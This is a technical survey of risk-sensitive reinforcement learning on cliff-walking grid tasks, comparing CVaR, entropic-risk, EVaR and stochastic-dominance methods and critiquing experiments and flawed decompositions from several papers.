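CVaR_α[Z(x)] = min over ξ of Σ p(x′) ξ(x′) CVaR_{ξ(x′)α}[Z(x′)]

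leaving out rewards and discounting. In Gagne and Dayan's example, the adversary multiplies the probability of state B by 10, so the level there rises from 0.1 to 1, which is the change in α that keeps an agent to its original plan.

Chow and colleagues (2015) turned the formula into value iteration over states and risk levels y. For each state and level, the agent takes the action with the best result after the adversary's choice. Because y is continuous, they store y × CVaR_y at selected levels and interpolate between them. Their version solves a linear program for every update.

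Stanko and Macek found a faster method. The function y × CVaR_y is the area under the quantile function from 0 to y, so its slope at y is the y-quantile. Their algorithm gets each next state's quantiles from these slopes, merges them into one sorted list weighted by the transition probabilities, and recomputes the area from that list. Its running time grows linearly with the number of transitions and stored levels.

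They also developed CVaR Q-learning for agents that don't know the transition probabilities. It keeps an estimate V of the VaR and an estimate C of the CVaR for every state, action and level. For a sampled return z, the updates are

V ← V + η [ 1 − 1{V ≥ z}/y ]

C ← (1 − η) C + η [ V + min(z − V, 0)/y ]

The VaR estimate stops changing on average when a fraction y of the samples lies at or below it, and C averages the Rockafellar-Uryasev expression evaluated at that value. The algorithm forms its targets by picking the best next action separately for each level and converting the resulting CVaRs into a single return distribution.

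Lim and Malik wrote in 2022 that it was unclear whether this method optimised static or nested CVaR. Hau, Delage and colleagues then showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that the decomposition can fail to recover the optimal policy, as did Godbout and Durand in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025).

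The method fails when it picks the best action separately at each level. On the three-by-three cliff, the safe path has the better CVaR for levels below 0.625 and the short path for levels above it. Taking the better value at each level and reading off the slopes gives a return of −60 with probability 0.625 and −40 with probability 0.375. No policy can produce this distribution, which has the same mean as the short path (−52.5) but no outcome worse than the safe path's.

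The error affects the answer if the agent enters the grid only half of the time and otherwise receives −55. Let α = 0.5. Always taking the safe path gives a CVaR of −60, because the worst half of outcomes is all −60. This is the true optimum, even among policies that use the budget. Always taking the short path gives −64.5. Value iteration over risk levels instead combines the impossible distribution with the −55 and gives about −58.1. It assigns the grid a level of exactly 0.625, where the two paths look equally good, so it may choose the worse one. The stored levels were exact in this calculation, so storing more of them would not help.

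The true problem requires the agent to commit to a policy before the adversary chooses ξ, but the value iteration lets the agent respond after seeing the new risk level. Swapping a maximum and a minimum can change the result. Bäuerle and Ott avoid this problem because they only swap two maximisations. For a fixed path, the decomposition gives the correct CVaR, −60 or −64.5. Stanko and Macek's procedure therefore makes each update faster but doesn't remove the error.

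The original three-by-three cliff would not reveal this flaw. A fall there leads to a worse return than a safe crossing, whatever the agent does next, so the adversary first raises the probability of falling under any plan. Its choice therefore doesn't depend on the agent's response, and the order doesn't matter.

### Discounting and late losses

With γ = 0.95, a fall that costs 40 at step 60 reduces the discounted return by less than 2. Discounting alone doesn't make an agent that optimises CVaR less careful later on. If nothing random happens before the agent reaches the cliff, discounting shrinks all the outcomes there by the same factor, so CVaR ranks them as before. At α = 0.5, the agent would take the safe path however long it had to wait.

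Earlier randomness changes this. Suppose the coin toss for a bonus of 20 happens 45 steps before the agent reaches the three-by-three cliff, so that discounting reduces everything on the grid to about a tenth. A clean run on the short path now reduces the return by about 4, and each fall reduces it by another 5. An agent that received the bonus would have to fall at least five times in a row to end below one that didn't receive it and had a clean run. Falls therefore have little effect on which episodes are in the worst half of outcomes (α = 0.5), which consists almost entirely of episodes without the bonus. In those episodes the agent should maximise its mean return, so it takes the short path.

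The budget shows the same effect. Measured in current units, any difference from the target doubles about every 14 steps, while the possible rewards stay the same size. Most episodes therefore end up so far above or below the target that caution no longer helps. A discount factor close to 1, or no discounting, is better for anyone who cares equally about early and late falls.

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, show that the shape of the discount function also matters. In their grid, the agent commits to one of six targets along a diagonal, each taking two more moves to reach than the one before. The payoffs are 40 or 0, 70 or 0, 40 or 10, a certain 20, 70 or 20, and 40 or 30. Where a target has two possible payoffs, they are equally likely. They compare exponential discounting at γ = 0.8 with hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward after t steps the weight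 1/(1 + t).

| Agent | Best target, exponential | Best target, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | second | first |
| Entropic risk, β = −0.5 | third | fifth |
| Entropic risk, β = −1.5 | fourth | sixth |

Hyperbolic discounting reduces a reward's weight heavily over the first few steps and only slightly over later ones. The risk-neutral agent therefore takes an earlier gamble, while the risk-averse agents wait longer for a safer payoff. From the fourth target to the sixth, a reward keeps 67% of its weight under hyperbolic discounting and 41% under exponential discounting. Someone who observed only the chosen targets could easily mistake a difference in discounting for a difference in risk aversion.

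Moghimi and colleagues extend the stock to any discount weights that never increase over time. The update divides by the ratio of the next weight to the current one instead of γ. Since this ratio can change, the policy must also depend on the time step, and the agent computes the policy backwards from a known final step. The method does not require indifference to γ, because it scores every outcome in the units of the first step. It can therefore optimise entropic risk under discounting, as well as CVaR.

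For episodes without a fixed end, they prove that agents with smooth utility functions become risk-neutral in the long run, under additional assumptions. Such an agent can follow its risk-sensitive plan up to a chosen horizon and then switch to a risk-neutral policy, with a bound on the resulting loss. The utility function for CVaR isn't smooth because it has a kink at the target.

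## Experiments that compute cliff policies from a known model

A planner that knows the slip probabilities can extend the hand calculation for the three-by-three cliff to larger grids. It works backwards from the last step to compute each policy's exact return distribution, then calculates the CVaR from that distribution. Because there is no exploration or training noise, any difference between two policies must come from their objectives or from an error in the method or the code.

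### A cliff with a time limit

Marthe and colleagues computed cliff policies from a known model in their 2025 paper on approximating CVaR through entropic risk. The agent walks past a cliff along the bottom of the grid, and on each step it has a 0.1 probability of moving in a random direction other than the one it chose. An episode lasts at most 15 steps. A fall gives −0.5, and reaching the goal at step h gives 1 − h/30, which decreases to 0.5 at the last step. An agent that does neither gets 0, and there is no penalty for individual steps.

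All the reward comes at the end, so the agent has collected zero reward while it still has choices to make. In *Risk-Sensitive Planning in Markov Decision Processes*, a doctoral thesis that repeats the experiment, Marthe (2026) points out that the best policies therefore depend only on the current cell and the time, not on past reward. This grid cannot test whether a method handles a budget correctly, but it does test whether optimising entropic risk, which is easy, leads to good policies for CVaR and for the probability of falling.

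### Entropic value at risk

For negative β, the number exp(β(Z − ℓ)) is at least 1 whenever the return Z is ℓ or lower, and it is positive otherwise. Its mean is therefore at least as large as the probability of a return of ℓ or lower:

P(Z ≤ ℓ) ≤ E[exp(βZ)] × exp(−βℓ)

Setting the right side equal to α and solving for ℓ gives a lower bound on the VaR. Each β gives a different bound, and the highest of them is the entropic value at risk (EVaR), which Ahmadi-Javid introduced in 2012:

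EVaR = max over β < 0 of { entropic risk at β − (log α)/β }

The user chooses α, and β is the value that maximises the expression. Both log α and β are negative, so the second term subtracts a positive penalty. A strongly negative β makes this penalty small but moves the entropic risk towards the worst possible return. EVaR is never higher than CVaR, which is never higher than VaR. EVaR is also coherent, so it avoids entropic risk's dependence on the units of reward.

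The bound can be loose. On the three-by-three cliff at α = 0.1, the short path has an EVaR cost of about 171, well above its CVaR cost of 115. An agent that optimises EVaR takes that path only if α exceeds about 0.97, compared with 0.625 for CVaR. Marthe notes that the bound is tighter when rewards arrive throughout an episode and looser when they are sparse, as they are in the 15-step grid.

EVaR remains attractive because it is much easier to optimise than CVaR. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Petrik and Grand-Clément, 2025) shows that a stationary policy can maximise either entropic risk or EVaR when there is no discounting and the process is sure to end. With a fixed limit, such as 15 steps, the best action can also depend on the time left.

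### Computing every entropic policy

An earlier method by Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh tries many values of β and keeps the policy with the best EVaR. Marthe and colleagues instead keep every policy that is optimal for some β, a set they call the optimality front, then compute each policy's actual CVaR and choose the policy with the best one. On the three-by-three cliff, the front consists of the short path and the safe path. Comparing their CVaRs gives the right path at every α, while using EVaR gives the wrong one when α is between 0.625 and 0.97.

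The front is finite because, for a given policy, E[exp(βZ)] is a sum of finitely many exponentials in β. Two different sums can be equal at only finitely many values of β. The best policy therefore stays the same between breakpoints, which can occur only at these values.

Their algorithm, DOLFIN, finds the breakpoints by working backwards from the last step. For each cell and time, it does the following.

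1. It takes an interval of β over which all later choices stay the same, and computes the return distribution of each action.
2. Starting from the end of the interval nearest zero, it finds the action with the best entropic risk and that action's lead ΔU over the runner-up.
3. It jumps from β to β(1 + ΔU/ΔR), where ΔR is the range of possible returns. A theorem guarantees that the best action does not change in between. At β = 0, where this formula would give no jump at all, the algorithm moves by 8ΔU/ΔR² instead.
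4. Close to a breakpoint the lead shrinks and so do the jumps, so the algorithm moves by a small fixed step until the best action changes. It records the breakpoint and splits the interval there.

Returns on the 15-step grid lie between −0.5 and 1, so ΔR is at most 1.5. If an action leads by 0.15 at β = −5, DOLFIN can skip directly to β = −5.5. On this grid, DOLFIN needed up to 100 times fewer evaluations of entropic risk than a search over evenly spaced values of β.

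In theory the number of breakpoints can grow exponentially with the number of states and steps, but random one-state problems with 50 actions had only 2.4 on average. A larger gap in the theory is that the best policy for CVaR may not be in the front, and Marthe writes that it is unclear whether anyone can prove a useful bound on the resulting loss.

### An agent that stops seeking the goal

With a risk-seeking β of 10, the agent walks along the cliff edge. At β = −5, it takes a longer route. At β = −10, it stays away from the cliff and no longer heads for the goal. In the top right corner, where it would have to move down to reach the goal, it moves up into the wall instead.

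This follows from the objective. Suppose an agent can either stay where it is for a certain return of 0, or head for the goal, with a probability p of falling on the way. Reaching the goal at the last moment returns 0.5, and falling returns −0.5. A risk-neutral agent goes if p is below 50%. The limit drops to about 7.6% at β = −5 and 0.67% at β = −10, because exp(−10 × return) is 148 for a fall and 1 for staying. An agent that maximises CVaR goes if p is below α/2, so here β = −5 corresponds to α ≈ 0.15 and β = −10 to α ≈ 0.013. Choosing a strongly negative β to make an agent careful may therefore make it do nothing, if doing nothing is safe.

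The paper's main text gives a slip probability of 0.3 for the figure showing these paths, but the appendix gives 0.1. The order of the behaviours makes sense with either value, but each behaviour would begin at a different β. The thesis uses 0.1.

### How much the best policy gains

Each entry in the table's first row is the exact result for the policy in the front that does best on that column's measure. The second row gives the exact results for the policy that optimises the exponential bound, which for CVaR is EVaR.

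| Policy | Falls | Misses the goal | CVaR, α = 0.05 | CVaR, α = 0.1 | CVaR, α = 0.2 | CVaR, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the front | 3.72% | 4.65% | −0.37 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Exponential bound | 3.85% | 4.67% | −0.39 | −0.08 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Risk-neutral | 4.50% | 4.84% | −0.43 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Nested | 100% | 100% | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The gain over the risk-neutral policy is small: the best policy avoids about one fall per 130 episodes. Its advantage in CVaR is 0.06 at α = 0.05 and 0.03 at α = 0.1, and it disappears by α = 0.5. Simulation would need about 5,000 episodes per policy to separate the two fall rates by two standard errors, whereas the exact calculation makes it certain that they differ.

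There is little room to improve CVaR on this grid. Marthe and colleagues also computed the lowest possible probabilities of falling and of missing the goal over all policies, including those that use the history, and these are again 3.72% and 4.65%. Even a policy that achieved both, and got the highest possible return in every other episode, would have a CVaR of only about −0.30 at α = 0.05. The step from −0.43 to −0.37 is therefore nearly half of the largest improvement one could hope for.

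The starting position probably explains much of this, because the textbook layout puts the agent right beside the cliff. If slips divide evenly among the other three directions, at least 3.3% of episodes end in a fall on the first move under any policy. The best policy would then prevent about two thirds of the preventable falls. A start one column further from the cliff would make a better test.

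At α = 0.1, optimising EVaR gave a CVaR of −0.08, worse than the 0.08 from ignoring risk. The resulting policy was too cautious for that α. This supports keeping the whole front, since the better policy was already in it.

The 2025 paper gives the policy from the exponential bound a fall probability of 3.38%, which cannot be right because the stated minimum over all policies is 3.72%. The table above uses the thesis's figure of 3.85%, which also fits the CVaR results. At α = 0.05, the policy chosen by EVaR has a VaR of 0, so the worst 5% of its episodes consist only of falls, which return −0.5, and episodes that return 0. A CVaR of −0.39 then implies that the policy falls in about 3.9% of episodes.

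The nested results are also suspicious. A CVaR of −0.5 at α = 0.5 means the agent falls at least half of the time, and neither the paper nor the thesis explains why. The result for α = 0.05 has a possible explanation, again assuming the textbook layout and evenly divided slips. When the agent moves up from the start, slips into the cliff make up two thirds of the worst 5% of outcomes. The other third are slips against a wall, after which the agent faces the same calculation. Over 15 steps, the nested value of moving up is practically −0.5, the same as stepping off the edge. At α = 0.5, though, slips into the cliff make up less than 7% of the worst half, so moving up should be clearly better. The baseline probably contains an error, which makes this row poor evidence against nested CVaR.

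### Scattered obstacles and a refuted method

A grid with hazards in many places offers more than two or three sensible routes. Stanko and Macek used a 40 × 60 grid with randomly placed obstacles, a task they took from Chow and colleagues. Each step gives a reward of −1, and hitting an obstacle gives −40 and ends the episode. With probability 0.05, the agent moves to a cell other than the intended one.

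Stanko and Macek ran their faster version of value iteration over 21 risk levels, spaced logarithmically so that more lie near zero. It converged in under 20 minutes in plain Python, whereas Chow and colleagues had reported hours with a specialised optimiser. For α = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1, they show the path the agent follows if it never slips, together with the algorithm's own estimates of the CVaR. The results are pictures of one sample grid and do not include the probability of hitting an obstacle or a comparison with another risk-averse method.

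The learning variant, CVaR Q-learning, ran on a smaller grid of 10 × 15 cells for 10,000 episodes. The step size started at 0.4 and was multiplied by 0.995 every ten episodes, ending at about 0.003. During training the agent maximised its mean return, but moved at random with probability ε = 0.5. This rate is very high, but with a lower one the agent mostly repeated the risk-neutral path and rarely updated the cells away from it, so its estimates for the safer routes stayed poor. Value iteration avoids this problem because it updates every cell in every round.

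Stanko and Macek report that the agent learned the optimal policies for several values of α from this single run. They also simulated 10,000 episodes at α = 0.1 and plotted the returns next to those of ordinary Q-learning.

Both algorithms rely on the decomposition over risk levels that Hau and colleagues and *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* later refuted. The paths are weak evidence that the method works, because a sound method might well have produced the same ones. The original three-by-three cliff does not expose the flaw, and much of an obstacle grid may not either, because hitting an obstacle is usually far worse than reaching the goal a few steps late. Other rules that miss the static optimum, such as Markov action selection, also tend to choose longer detours as α falls, so a sensible-looking path is not enough to distinguish between these methods.

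A more telling check would compare the CVaR that the algorithm predicts with the CVaR that its policy achieves, because the flaw makes the prediction too optimistic. Stanko and Macek could have done this with their 10,000 simulated episodes, but they used them only for the comparison with Q-learning.

After Q-learning, Stanko and Macek's agent chooses actions by a rule much like Lim and Malik's, rather than taking the action with the best stored CVaR. They prove that this rule cannot lower the CVaR when the stored distributions belong to some stationary policy. The distributions from CVaR Q-learning need not belong to any policy, so here the rule is only a heuristic, as they acknowledge. It could still repair some of the damage, in which case good behaviour would be even weaker evidence about the decomposition. They also list the convergence of CVaR Q-learning as unproved.

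### Craters, and a switch of route

Muni and colleagues tested their method, which tracks a stock and spreads the shortfall over the episode, on a 4 × 5 grid with craters. Each step gives a reward of −1 and a crater gives −10. A crater doesn't end the episode, so the agent can incur this penalty more than once. The agent moves as intended with probability 0.75. Otherwise it usually slips sideways, with probability about 0.11 to each side, and occasionally moves backwards. The discount factor is 0.9.

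They used 5,000 stock values between −110 and 110, a spacing of 0.044. With that spacing, their bound guarantees an error of at most about 0.4/α, which is 4 at α = 0.1 and 40 at α = 0.01. Since returns here lie between −100 and 0, the guarantee is of little use for very small α. The gap between the version that rounds the stock down and the one that rounds it up is a better guide to the error, and in the experiment it closed as the spacing got finer.

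Muni and colleagues simulated 10,000 episodes with each of the policies for risk levels α from 0.01 to 1. As α decreased, the agent entered fewer craters and the lower tail of its returns shrank. For small α, its CVaR was better than that of the risk-neutral policy. Between α = 0.5 and 0.6, it switched from a corridor along the bottom of the grid to a longer and safer route. These simulations measure the CVaR that the policies achieve, which was not checked for the obstacle grid. At α = 0.01, however, the estimate depends on only the 100 worst episodes.

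The crater counts in these results are discounted too. With γ = 0.9, a crater entered at step 7 counts for less than half of one entered at the start. A lower count can therefore mean that the agent enters craters later, less often, or both.

The Q-learning version trained for 75,000 episodes. Each episode began in a random safe cell, and the rate of random moves decreased from 1 to 0.1. Random starts let the agent see every part of the grid even when it rarely deviates from its preferred route, which helps with the problem that led Stanko and Macek to use ε = 0.5. Muni and colleagues repeated the training with ten random seeds and compared the results with those of value iteration, which uses the true transition probabilities. The results agreed closely at most risk levels.

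They differed slightly between α = 0.5 and 0.6, where Q-learning also varied more from seed to seed. The two routes have almost the same CVaR at those levels, so a small error in the learned values is enough to change the route. Because the routes are visibly different, anyone who judges a learned policy by its path near a switching point could conclude that learning failed even though the policy's CVaR is close to the best possible.

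## Experiments in which agents learn cliff grids by trial and error

A learning agent has to infer the slip probabilities from its own episodes, which it generates with a policy that is still changing. Its final path therefore depends on its objective, on errors in its estimates and on any random moves left in its policy. Four studies trained risk-averse agents on cliff grids in this way, and they differ mainly in how well their designs separate these three causes.

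### Fewer episodes on the three-by-three cliff

Yu and colleagues trained CDPG to optimize static CVaR at α = 0.1 or α = 1 on the three-by-three cliff, where the agent slips with probability 0.2 when it is above the cliff. At each training episode, they ran the current policy for ten test episodes and recorded the mean cost. They averaged the results over ten independent runs.

At α = 0.1 the agent learned the safe path, and its test cost became stable. At α = 1 the test cost kept varying widely, as expected on the short path. Without discounting, the mean of ten episodes on the short path has a standard deviation of about 9, larger than the 7.5 gap between the two paths' mean costs. Averaging over ten runs reduces the standard deviation to about 3. The test costs therefore give only a rough measure of how much mean return the cautious agent gives up, but the hand calculation gives the exact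 figure for this grid.

A risk level of 0.1 also makes the learning problem easy. At that level, the safe path is better whenever the slip probability is above about 4%, so an agent could underestimate the true 20% by a factor of almost five and still choose correctly. The risk-neutral agent has less room for error, because it would wrongly choose the safe path if it overestimated the slip probability as more than 29%.

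Yu and colleagues compared CDPG with the sampling-based policy gradient of Tamar and colleagues, which estimates the CVaR gradient directly from the returns of sampled episodes. CDPG needed about a quarter as many episodes but slightly more computing time. The reduction in episodes makes sense because, at α = 0.1, the sampled gradient uses only 4% of the episodes on the short path, whereas CDPG can also use the falls stored in its learned distributions. Re-evaluating the policy after every change takes the most computing time in CDPG. Starting each evaluation from the previous estimate, and stopping once the estimate no longer improved, made training about five times faster.

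### Two routes with nearly equal means

On the three-by-three cliff, the safe path has a better tail but a worse mean. *Beyond Expectations* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) uses a cliff where the short and long routes have similar mean returns. It modifies the cliff from OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, so that the agent sometimes slips and moves in a random direction. A fall gives −1, reaching the goal gives +1, and either ends the episode. There is no penalty per step, so a detour reduces the return only because the reward at the goal is discounted more. Cen and colleagues brought the mean returns close together by tuning the slip probability and the discount factor γ.

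Their objective is based on second-order stochastic dominance, which compares whole distributions without choosing a risk level. Return X dominates return Y at second order if

E[(s − X)⁺] ≤ E[(s − Y)⁺] for every target s

so that X has no larger a mean shortfall than Y, whatever the target. The name comes from the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of a return of s or lower. First-order dominance compares these functions directly. Second-order dominance compares the areas under them up to s, and that area equals the mean shortfall.

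The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula gives the CVaR at level α as the maximum over s of s minus the mean shortfall below s divided by α. If X has no larger a mean shortfall than Y at any s, then X has at least as high a CVaR at every α. The converse is also true, so X second-order dominates Y exactly when its CVaR is at least as high at every risk level, including α = 1, where CVaR is the mean. Anyone who maximises the mean of an increasing, concave utility function would then also rate X at least as highly as Y.

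Suppose the safe route always returns 0.5, while the risky one returns 0.7 with probability 0.875 and −0.9 with probability 0.125. Both have a mean of 0.5. For α of 0.125 or more, the CVaR of the risky route is 0.7 − 0.2/α, which is 0.3 at α = 0.5 and reaches 0.5 only at α = 1. For smaller α, it is −0.9. The safe route has the higher CVaR at every α below 1, so an agent with any such α should take it. The same would hold for the three-by-three cliff at a slip probability of 2/7, where both paths have a mean return of −60.

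Because the two routes have equal mean returns, a preference for the safe route cannot come from a higher mean, so the design isolates risk. However, it cannot show how much mean return an agent would give up for a better tail, because taking the safe route does not lower the mean.

Many pairs of distributions have no dominance relation. At the original slip probability of 0.2, the short path on the three-by-three cliff has the better mean and the safe path has the better CVaR at low α, so neither dominates. Cen and colleagues therefore look for a policy that no other policy dominates by more than a small margin. Their algorithm, Learning with Stochastic Dominance (LSD), repeats the following steps.

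1. It samples episodes from the current policy and from a candidate for its replacement.
2. It finds the target s, within a preset interval, at which the candidate's mean shortfall compares worst with the current policy's.
3. It changes the candidate to reduce its mean shortfall below that s.
4. If the candidate has become better by the required margin even at its worst target, it replaces the current policy. If no candidate manages this within a set number of attempts, the algorithm stops.

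On the original three-by-three cliff, LSD could stop at either path, depending on where it started, because neither path dominates the other. Its convergence theorem relies on convexity, which Cen and colleagues establish for problems where the parameters do not affect the sampling probabilities, such as choosing a portfolio. In reinforcement learning, changing the policy's parameters changes how likely each episode is, so the theorem does not cover their cliff experiment.

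In that experiment, they compared LSD with REINFORCE, the classic policy gradient method for maximizing mean return. The two learned policies had mean returns of 0.484 and 0.479. The LSD policy had a smaller mean shortfall at the targets they plotted, and the REINFORCE policy fell more often. For a target above every possible return, the mean shortfall is the target minus the mean return, so the policy with the smaller shortfall has the higher mean. If LSD also has the smaller shortfall at such targets, its mean return is 0.484.

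Cen and colleagues do not state the slip probability, γ or the number of runs. The number of runs matters because a risk-neutral learner is almost indifferent between routes with equal mean returns. Chance could lead it to either one, so a single risky REINFORCE policy is weak evidence of what the method usually learns. A safe LSD policy would be more informative if it recurred across many runs while the REINFORCE policies varied.

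### A rover with noisy steering

Coache and Jaimungal replaced the grid with a continuous landscape. A rover takes nine steps from left to right, moving up or down at each step. The start and the goal are at height 0, and heights up to 1 count as cliff. Each step carries a penalty of 1 plus the square of the vertical distance moved. Landing in the cliff adds another 100, and finishing at height x adds x². The rover can choose only the mean of each vertical move, between −4 and 4. The actual move varies around that mean with a standard deviation of 1.5, which represents slipping on sand or similar terrain.

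The rover cannot turn this noise off, so it can protect itself only by staying higher. A rover that aims for height 4 is two standard deviations above the edge and has a 2.3% chance of falling at that step. At height 3 the chance is 9.1%, and at height 5 it is 0.4%. Extra height requires more vertical movement on the way up and on the way down. If the cliff begins one step after the start, as on the textbook grid, the rover can aim no higher than 4 on its first move, so under any policy it has at least a 2.3% chance of falling on that move.

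Coache and Jaimungal used three nested risk measures: the mean, CVaR and a penalised CVaR. With α = 0.2, the adversary in nested CVaR can raise the chance of falling at height 4 from 2.3% to about 11%. This raises the expected fall cost at that step from 2.3 to 11, which makes climbing further more attractive. The penalised CVaR penalises the adversary for changing the probabilities. With no penalty it equals the ordinary CVaR, and with a very large penalty it approaches the mean. The cliff required larger penalties than the paper's financial examples because its costs are larger. The choice of penalty therefore depends on the units of cost, much as the choice of β does in entropic risk.

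Each learned policy was run for 30,000 evaluation episodes, and the results were plotted as the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the rover's height at each step and the distribution of total reward. The risk-neutral rover stayed near the cliff to reduce vertical movement. More risk-averse rovers kept farther away, and the lower tail of their total reward was less severe. This is evidence that a nested objective can improve the lower tail of the whole episode's return, even though it does not optimise that tail directly.

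The 30,000 episodes measure each policy very precisely. A fall rate of 1%, for example, would have a standard error of about 0.06 percentage points. They do not show how much the policies would differ if training were repeated. Coache and Jaimungal do not report the number of training runs for this experiment.

### Safety margins on a grid without slips

Jonnalagadda and colleagues used the textbook cliff without slips. They tested their own method, Relaxed-RS-AC, at three values of β, entropic Q-learning at two, and three CVaR methods at α = 0.1, including the SDPG method of Singh and colleagues. The figures below are the numbers of moves in the final episodes, over five random seeds.

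| Method | Setting | Moves, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed-RS-AC | risk-averse, β = −0.01 | 17.0 ± 1.63 |
| Relaxed-RS-AC | risk-neutral, β = 0 | 15.45 ± 0.74 |
| Relaxed-RS-AC | risk-seeking, β = 0.01 | 15.0 ± 0.0 |
| Entropic Q-learning | risk-averse, β = −0.01 | 20.50 ± 3.79 |
| Entropic Q-learning | risk-seeking, β = 0.01 | 15.50 ± 1.07 |
| CVaR-PG | α = 0.1 | 14.5 ± 1.02 |
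| D4PG-CVaR | α = 0.1 | 14.2 ± 1.6 |
| SDPG-CVaR | α = 0.1 | 16.72 ± 6.64 |

Maps of the cells visited in 15 evaluation episodes show the same order for Relaxed-RS-AC, with the risk-averse agent farthest from the cliff. Jonnalagadda and colleagues say that the CVaR methods keep no consistent safety margin.

On this grid, however, the 13-move edge path is the best deterministic policy for every β and every α. None of the methods averaged 13 moves. The risk-seeking agent took 15 moves every time, so it missed the optimum for its own objective. Jonnalagadda and colleagues acknowledge that a positive β does not guarantee that training finds the shortest route. Two of the CVaR methods came closest to 13, which could mean that they solved the problem best, or that they walked along the edge while acting randomly enough to fall.

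The differences between the agents are also uncertain. If the standard deviations describe variation between seeds, the gap of 1.55 moves between the risk-averse and risk-neutral agents is about two standard errors, which is weak evidence with five seeds. The gap between the risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents is even smaller.

The agent's own random moves could produce a margin, because the policy samples its actions from a softmax and can step off the edge by accident. Jonnalagadda and colleagues give enough information to estimate how random the policy was. They relate β to a normalised risk preference ρ by β = ρ × |mean return| / variance, and report that β = 0.01 corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.6. The variance of the risk-neutral policy's return was therefore about 60 times the size of its mean. An average of one fall every seven episodes would produce this ratio, and without slips only the policy's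 own randomness can cause falls.

Given such randomness, risk preference affects the best route. Under entropic risk, a rare loss of 100 counts as about 172 for a risk-averse agent with β = −0.01 and about 63 for a risk-seeking agent with β = 0.01. With ε-greedy moves, the path one row up therefore becomes better than the edge once ε exceeds roughly 0.4% for the risk-averse agent, 0.8% for the risk-neutral one and 1.2% for the risk-seeking one. The three agents disagree about leaving the edge only within this narrow range. A softmax policy can also become less random during training, which gives all three agents less reason to stay away from the edge.

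The critic, the part of Relaxed-RS-AC that estimates values, is another possible cause. Its update target for a move from cell x to cell x′ is

βr + γ [ V(x′) + log q(x′ | x) ]

where V is β times the estimated value and q is a learned model of the next cell. The log q term comes from an approximation that avoids having to estimate the mean of an exponential. When q is accurate, this term averages to −H, where H is the entropy of the next cell, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Jonnalagadda and colleagues prove that the critic then performs ordinary risk-neutral learning with the reward βr − γH. The exponential weighting of bad outcomes has disappeared.

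To compare policies, the agent divides these values by β, which turns the reward into r − γH/β. With β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is r − 99H, a penalty for unpredictability. With β = −0.01 it is r + 99H, a bonus. H is zero when the transitions and the policy are both deterministic, though the paper gives only the first condition. The model q takes only the current cell as input, so randomly chosen actions make the next cell unpredictable even on a grid without slips.

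The term can be large. If a policy makes its preferred move 97% of the time and each of the other three 1% of the time, H is about 0.17 away from the walls. The risk-averse agent gets a bonus of nearly 17 per step, on a grid where a step costs 1. The term would favour longer, more random paths for the risk-averse agent and regular paths for the risk-seeking agent, which matches their standard deviations of 1.63 and 0.0. The actual effect must have been weaker than this calculation suggests, because a bonus of 17 per step would leave the agent no reason to reach the goal.

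Entropic Q-learning does not use this critic but shows the same ordering. Without slips, the next cell is certain once the agent chooses a move, so the exact values this method should learn do not depend on β. Its gap of five moves must come from incomplete training, approximation or random actions. Approximation is a plausible cause for every method in the comparison, because the agents use 20 features to represent values for the 38 cells outside the cliff. A bad experience in one cell therefore also lowers the estimates for others. Relaxed-RS-AC also trained for only 500 episodes.

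Jonnalagadda and colleagues also ran the methods on a windy grid, which has random crosswinds but no cliff. The risk-averse and risk-neutral Relaxed-RS-AC agents took almost the same number of moves on average, 17.97 and 18.12, whereas their path lengths had differed clearly on the deterministic cliff grid. The risk-seeking agent averaged 17.25 moves. D4PG-CVaR and SDPG-CVaR took the longest paths, averaging 19.76 and 20.00 moves.

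Path length is a poor measure of caution. A fall sends the agent back to the start, so a careless agent can take more moves than a careful one. These restarts could explain some of the large standard deviation for SDPG-CVaR. But one fall every seven episodes would add only about one move to the average length while lowering the mean return by about 15. A 15-move path could run one row above the edge, or along the edge with one step back and forth. After 15 episodes without a fall, the true fall rate could still be up to 18%, at 95% confidence.

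### What the four designs can show

| Study | Source of randomness | Objective | Training runs | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | slip above the cliff, probability 0.2 | static CVaR | 10 | mean test cost, distance from the safe path |
| Cen and colleagues | random moves, probability not stated | second-order dominance | not stated | mean and distribution of returns |
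| Coache and Jaimungal | noise in every vertical move | nested mean, CVaR and penalised CVaR | not stated | heights, distribution of rewards |
| Jonnalagadda and colleagues | the policy's own random moves | nested entropic risk | 5 | path length, cells visited |

The three-by-three cliff gives the clearest evidence of a trade-off between mean and tail costs. At α = 0.1, the agent's mean cost is 60 instead of 52.5, but its CVaR cost is 60 instead of 115. Both the mean and the CVaR can be calculated from the path, without simulation.

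The rover also faces a trade-off, because extra height requires vertical movement in every episode but prevents falls in only a few. If the risk-neutral policy is close to optimal, any safer policy must have a worse mean return. Quantifying this trade-off would require a table of means and CVaRs for the learned policies, alongside the plots of their heights and rewards.

On Cen and colleagues' grid, the agent improves the tail of its returns while barely lowering the mean. This shows sensitivity to risk under the most favorable conditions, since even slight risk aversion should decide the choice. Jonnalagadda and colleagues show only that the paths differ. To show that risk aversion caused the difference, they would need to hold the policy's randomness fixed, measure returns and falls, and check that the longer path has the better tail.

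### Learning about a cliff while avoiding it

An agent that keeps away from the cliff gathers little data about it. Overestimates of the danger therefore last longer than underestimates, because an agent that overestimates the danger stays away and never finds out, while one that underestimates it keeps walking near the edge and soon corrects the error.

Risk aversion makes a learner more likely to abandon a good path after bad luck. A simple learner on the three-by-three cliff crosses the slippery cell four times, estimates the slip probability as the fraction of crossings that end in a fall, and then follows whichever path looks better. The true slip probability is 0.2, which makes the short path better for both a risk-neutral agent and one with α = 0.8. The risk-neutral agent abandons the short path only after two or more falls, which happens 18% of the time. The agent with α = 0.8 abandons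 it after a single fall, and at least one fall happens 59% of the time. Neither would return to the short path without exploration.

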